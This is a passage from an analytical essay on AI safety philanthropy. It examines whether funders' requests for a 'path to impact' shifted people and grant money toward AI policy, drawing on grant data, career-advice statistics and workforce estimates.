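where a and b show how much each kind of work matters. For a fixed total number of people, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b/a. If both exponents are ½, the best split is equal, and moving about 73 researchers into advocacy would raise progress by about 22 per cent. If b is 3.6 times a, the existing split is already right. Green-Lowe's count can't tell us which is closer to the truth. The model also assumes that researchers would make equally good advocates, and one commenter pointed out that the two jobs need very different skills.

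In reply, Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it valued the group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills. Open Philanthropy also set an "especially high bar" for groups registered under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which can lobby much more freely than ordinary charities. It said few donors were willing to support these groups because of political sensitivities and because gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, replied that its donors couldn't fund all the promising AI policy work it knew of.

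Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to CAIP, and Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Tristan Williams, who worked at CAIP, later estimated that advocacy received about 2.5 per cent of AI safety funding, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. Williams acknowledged that CAIP had hired too quickly and that two founding members had left early. People familiar with the funders told Williams that CAIP's own failings explained its difficulties better than any general opposition to advocacy did.

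Some people defended the research. One commenter thought the field still lacked good enough answers, so both practical and abstract work remained important. Funders also worried that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or produce a bad law that would be hard to repeal. Such failures can do more lasting harm than a useless paper, which mostly wastes money.

Green-Lowe also wanted funders to score proposals against written criteria and publish the scores, with points for measurable results such as meetings with officials and changes to bills. CAIP had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and said offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills. One grantmaker objected that advocates could earn points by arranging useless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total score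 if it explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately chose managers with different principles.

Scores would tell rejected applicants more than the letters CAIP received. They would be less useful for comparing research with advocacy, because someone would still have to decide how many citations are worth one amendment. But Green-Lowe was right to ask who is supposed to read a governance paper and what they will do differently afterward. Coefficient Giving had already included a similar test in its governance call. It said that successful research projects would often be aimed at a specific audience, and suggested asking whether any likely finding would have concrete implications for policy or strategy. Reviewers who applied that test strictly would reject many of the papers Green-Lowe complained about.

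However, they wouldn't necessarily fund more advocates. The call's six subject areas were technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Lobbying wasn't one of them, though applicants could propose other kinds of project. Most of the work the call described was developing and checking proposals, which is two or more steps from a decision on Green-Lowe's scale.

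In 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeated the estimate of 3.6 researchers per advocate but applied it to US AI safety as a whole, although Green-Lowe had left out technical researchers. It added that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations discussion of AI mentioned "takeover". That count shows that few participants raised the subject, but not that more advocates would have persuaded them to.

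### New money in 2026

Funders expected to give far more in 2026 than in 2025. The figures below are from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and many are rough estimates. The last column shows who sets out the path to impact, where known.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who sets out the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Often its staff; founders too in Project Tailwind |
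| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Its staff, who attach numerical predictions to their recommendations |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No open application listed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | No open application listed |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Each evaluator judges the case separately |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million | Applicants, for career transition grants |

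Some of these estimates are uncertain. The directory estimated Longview's annual total by doubling its total for the first half of the year, and BlueDot's own figures already add up to more than twice the amount the directory lists. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to one another.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest newcomer. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI resilience, which includes model safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. A group whose path to impact depends on stricter rules for OpenAI might reasonably doubt that the foundation is the right funder.

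Asking for a path to impact on an application form affects only the money people can apply for. According to the directory, even Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures together expect to give $350 million, more than 14 times the combined estimate for Lightcone Commons and BlueDot. Someone without contacts can send a convincing case to the two smaller funders, but would first have to get the attention of the two larger ones.

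## Did the demand for a path to impact move people into policy?

Far more people work on AI policy now than in 2015, when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. Over the same period, more funders began asking applicants for a path to impact. For the request to have caused some of the growth, four things must all be true:

1. Funders or advisers asked people for a path to impact.
2. The request changed what those people proposed or which career they chose.
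3. Answers that led to policy did better than answers that led elsewhere.
4. More people moved into policy than other causes can explain.

### Who had to state a path

80,000 Hours advised several times as many people each year as the Long-Term Future Fund supported, but its application didn't ask for a path to impact. 80,000 Hours (2025) gives these figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
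|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, is only a rough acceptance rate because some calls follow applications from the year before. Part of the tenfold rise in applications probably came from advertising. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships in two and a half years, then cut back because the promotions weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

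Many people on those calls may have heard a good argument for going into policy. They could have followed that recommendation without writing down a path to impact.

Grant applicants did have to answer the question, but there were fewer of them. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. If a third were for policy, and a tenth of those recipients had chosen policy because the form made them think about impact, that would be about nine people a year. If half had, it would be about 44. These fractions are invented, and the estimates leave out rejected applicants, who might also have changed direction.

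Some people were asked for a path to impact only after they had chosen policy. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to its 2021 fellowship how their plans fitted the fellowship's goals, but they had already decided to apply for policy jobs in Washington.

### What people say influenced them

In the best-documented cases, people moved into policy because someone suggested a job or offered them money. An adviser suggested AI policy to Cullen O'Keefe, and a Future Fund regrantor wrote to Braden Leach with an offer. Elizabeth gives the clearest account of a form affecting someone's plans, but it concerned the size of one project, not a change of field.

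Surveys cover more people, though they weren't designed to test this question. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes one that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to be especially valuable, and 217 responded. They listed influences on their lives since their teenage years, then chose up to four that had most increased the good they expected to do.

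Respondents made 867 picks. According to Rose, about 38 per cent were for particular people, organisations, publications or meeting places. The rest included medical school, a supportive family and a generally altruistic outlook. Open Philanthropy also asked about 34 specific influences, and none received more than 10 per cent of the total credit. 80,000 Hours was among the strongest influences on several measures.

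The 34 influences in the survey were organisations, publications and places to meet, so respondents could mention an application form only if they thought of it unprompted. Most of the reported effects probably dated from 2015 to 2018, before the growth in policy jobs. The survey also missed most people who had considered this work and given up. Open Philanthropy could see each respondent's answers and funded some of the organisations being rated, which may have made respondents less critical.

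Respondents to other surveys also credited personal contacts and career advice. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7 per cent named personal contacts among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, and 37.1 per cent named the 80,000 Hours website. In the 2024 survey, personal connections again came first, and 34 per cent named 80,000 Hours.

When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61 per cent said it had influenced their careers more than any related organisation or resource. It recruited respondents through its newsletter, its podcast and lists of people it had helped, so the high figure is unsurprising. Only 2 per cent named EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, as an influence. Few users would have applied there for a grant, so the low figure mostly reflects how few people the fund reached.

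These surveys asked what had helped people do more good, but didn't separate those who went into policy from those who went into technical research. They show that advice and personal contacts matter to careers, but can't show whether either one moved people toward policy or toward technical research.

### Placements through 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, including some volunteer projects and grants. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or about 426, because reports arrive late or not at all. It later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). It had also recorded 604 career changes by the end of 2022 but estimated that there had been about 2,000.

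It breaks the placements down by employer, which isn't enough to work out how many were in policy, because someone who joins OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute may do research, policy or operations.

The jobs on the board are a rough substitute. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed from March 2023 to March 2026, using the skill tags its staff gave each one.

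| Employer | Listings | Share tagged "policy" |
|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 24% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 55% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% |

Many employers don't fit any of the four categories, so the rows don't add up to the total. Nearly half of the policy posts were also tagged "research", so many of them probably involved studying policy rather than making it.

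If all 142 placements recorded in 2024 had been in AI, with the same share in policy as the listings, about 35 would have been in policy. If the true total was 426, that number would be about 104. But the job board also covers other problems, and only about a quarter of its clicks that year went to AI safety and policy posts. If a quarter of the placements were in AI, the estimate falls to between 9 and 26. Unreported placements don't affect the percentage in policy unless people in policy are more or less likely than others to report their jobs.

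80,000 Hours also searches for candidates for employers. It has run 491 searches since 2023 and knows of 24 placements that were at least partly due to them, about one for every 20 searches. In a job advertisement, 80,000 Hours (2026) says roughly half of the people eventually hired for these posts were never in its database, so its search could not have found them.

80,000 Hours put policy first in its career ranking in August 2024, too recently for any of these figures to show what happened afterwards. It estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the year in which they mainly use its services, so some of the effect may not appear until 2028.

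### How much grant money went to policy

If the question steered people towards policy, one might expect the funders that relied on applicants' answers to give policy a larger share of their money. In the comparison below, a grant counts as policy if its main purpose is to study, design or promote rules for AI, or to prepare someone for that work. Research on AI models counts as technical, and general forecasting and training count as neither.

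| Funder | Who set out the path | Grants compared | Policy's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Applicants, then managers | 12 selected grants | 21% |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly its staff | AI grants in 2025 | At most 63% |
| FTX Future Fund | Regrantors | AI regrants to June 2022 | 9% to 55% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Applicants, with each recommender free to disagree | Four examples from 2023 | 14% |

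The Long-Term Future Fund's figure comes from its offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which displays and labels 12 past grants. The four labelled as policy received $280,708 of the $1,345,132 total. Most of that was a single grant of $231,608 for surveys at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Without it, policy's share would be 4 per cent. All four grants paid for research, and none was for a job in government. The offshoot chose which grants to display, so policy's share of everything the fund supported could be quite different.

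For Coefficient Giving, only an upper limit can be calculated. Manifund lists $409 million in donations for 2025, and the funder's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year. That leaves at most 63 per cent for everything else, including courses and other field-building. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's earlier grants into policy and non-policy, mostly by name. This method is quick but unreliable, because it is often hard to tell from a name what the money is for.

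The range for the FTX Future Fund comes from two of its largest AI regrants. Of about $11 million, $1 million went to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI policy and immigration, and $5 million went to Ought for technical work. Policy therefore received between 9 and 55 per cent.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's share depends heavily on the definition of policy. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives four examples of its 2023 grants:

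| Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|
| Campaign for Responsible AI | $250,000 |
| AI Impacts | $341,000 |
| Apollo Research | $882,000 |
| Alignment Research Center's evaluations team | $325,000 |

Only the campaign counts as policy under the rule above, so policy's share is 14 per cent. Including AI Impacts, which does forecasting research, raises it to 33 per cent. The other two recipients test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and 80,000 Hours counts designing such tests as "technical AI governance". Including them as well would raise the share to 100 per cent.

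The samples are too small and the ranges too wide to rank the funders. The funders' missions also differ, which would affect the result. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly made small grants to individuals, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average AI safety grant was $274,000, which is more useful to a policy institute with staff to pay. A fund for individuals could give little to policy because policy groups sought funding elsewhere.

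A funder's choices also depend on who else is giving and who will accept its money. A recommender in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round wrote, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety but had stopped supporting several kinds of work. Many think tanks outside the United States also didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. A smaller funder may fill gaps left by a large one without changing its mind about which work is best.

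The Long-Term Future Fund was too small to have redirected much money itself. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2024 the fund gave $4 million to AI safety, compared with $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Raising the fund's policy share from 21 to 42 per cent would have moved $840,000 into policy, or about 1 per cent of the three funders' total.

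A better test would compare one funder's grants before and after it changed its form, with the same managers and a similar budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund shortened its question about impact in one later form. But its recommenders changed from round to round, and in 2024 it began dividing them into tracks, so a change in its grants would be hard to attribute to the shorter question.

### The case that the question favoured technical research

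Asking for a path to impact might have made policy less attractive to funders. A technical applicant can often describe an experiment, its possible result and the researchers who could use it, but a policy applicant has to argue that a particular rule would help. Even experienced funders have found that argument difficult to make.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives two examples of goals that could help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might produce economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or leave less time to prepare. An applicant can explain every step towards a goal and still be rejected if the funder doesn't know whether achieving it would make things better or worse.

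Other people in the field were unsure too. Researchers ran the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* because a lack of "strategic clarity" seemed to be a key bottleneck for AI governance. In October and November 2022, they wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and what overall plan they had for managing advanced AI.

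The policy master's degree ranked low among the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 examples, which fits this account. But the scores behind those examples also reflected the applicant's ability, the cost and the quality of any mentor.

Technical paths to impact can also look more complete than they are. The Future Fund, for example, explained its grant to Ought without saying how the leading companies would come to use the method. A reviewer who looked closely at adoption would find a weak step in many technical proposals as well as in policy ones.

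Reviewers could also find policy answers easy to accept. Zvi Mowshowitz gave a promise to write AI policy papers as an example of a story that recommenders readily recognised. Reviewers might therefore have favoured policy if they checked whether a story sounded familiar, but technical work if they tested each step.

Open Philanthropy could also fund policy careers through its fellowship without knowing which rule would help. Asking for a path to impact may have disadvantaged individual policy applicants at some funds, but there is too little evidence to say that it held back policy work as a whole.

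### How fast the policy workforce grew

Stephen McAleese has made the most useful estimates of how many people work in AI safety. In 2022 he counted about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance research, and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated about 600 and 500. The non-technical share rose from 25 to 45 per cent, which looks like a large move towards policy.

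Much of that rise may come from how McAleese counted. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He also included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022. Growth from 100 to 500 in three years is 71 per cent a year, more than twice the roughly 30 per cent a year he reported for non-technical work.

His 2025 tables also list when each organisation began, which allows a check that doesn't depend on the earlier count.

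| Full-time equivalents in 2025 | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| At organisations founded by 2022 | 361 | 294 |
| At organisations founded in 2023 or later | 243 | 195 |
| Newer organisations' share | 40% | 40% |

New organisations account for the same share of both fields. Organisations that already existed in 2022 now have 294 non-technical workers, nearly three times his total for that year. Either they grew very quickly or the 2022 count missed many people. The tables give only current sizes, so we can't tell which is true. If older organisations in both fields grew at similar rates, the balance between technical and non-technical work hardly changed.

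The 2025 figures may still be too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his estimates for earlier years upwards, and suggested that he might be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese thought the revisions came partly from including more organisations and partly from a change in method. He had previously assumed that organisations start small and grow, but now applied each one's current size to every year since its founding.

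The "non-technical" category is also a poor match for policy careers. It includes forecasters, campaigners, grantmakers and people who support whistleblowers, but the tables have no row for Congress or Horizon's fellows, so they leave out many of the people policy fellowships most clearly helped.

McAleese also found more than 300 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022. Some of them may have been doing similar work already and added the label when the subject became popular.

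### What else changed after 2022

McAleese's graphs show the non-technical side of AI safety growing faster from around 2023. By then, 80,000 Hours had been recommending AI policy for about six years, and Open Philanthropy's policy fellowship was two years old. Asking for a path to impact was also already common, so it can't by itself explain why growth sped up, although it might have affected what people did once there were more jobs.

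ChatGPT better explains the timing. OpenAI released it in November 2022, just as the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was ending. One of the people who ran the survey later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had changed the work to be done, partly by opening policy windows. ChatGPT could also have moved people into policy directly, by persuading students and officials that powerful AI was closer than they had thought.

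80,000 Hours' job board listed an average of 63 AI posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023, about a year before 80,000 Hours moved policy to the top of its ranking, so the new ranking can't have caused that increase. 80,000 Hours gave the new jobs as one of its reasons for moving policy to the top. The actual growth may have been smaller than the listings suggest, because staff choose which jobs to list and had become better at finding them.

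Governments created many of the new posts. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ 85 of the 195 non-technical workers at newer organisations in McAleese's tables. The British institute also has 50 technical staff. It posted 215 of the 386 listings from public institutions on the 80,000 Hours job board.

AI safety funders and advisers may still have affected who got these jobs. Alexandra Souly, for example, joined the British institute after receiving one of Coefficient Giving's career grants. Even if the institute would otherwise have hired someone equally skilled, such a grant could matter if the grantee worried more about catastrophic risks or knew more about them.

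The effect of changing expert opinion is harder to separate from these events. Experts became more enthusiastic about governance as models improved and governments began to act, and 80,000 Hours cited their enthusiasm when it changed its ranking. Advice based on those opinions probably sent some people into policy, but recommending policy work is different from asking each person to work out a path to impact.

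Fellowships, including Horizon's, offered a salary as well as advice. GovAI (2025), the annual report of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships that year, and that alumni of its programmes went on to places including Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Most applicants to these programmes presumably already wanted to work on governance, so their later jobs can't show what first interested them. Still, a salary and a place in a congressional office remove obstacles that a question on a form does not.

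Horizon could measure the effect of its training, contacts and grants by comparing people who narrowly got into its Career Accelerator with those who narrowly missed a place. That comparison wouldn't measure the effect of asking applicants about impact. To measure that, a programme would have to include the question on only some application forms, chosen at random.

Paths to impact probably did move people into policy when a funder's own staff wrote them and the funder then paid for the jobs. Open Philanthropy's investigators had to make an internal case for their grants, and it funded both the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the first Washington fellowships. Some of the people hired would have worked on technology policy anyway, though the fellowships were partly meant to bring in technical people who had never worked in policy.
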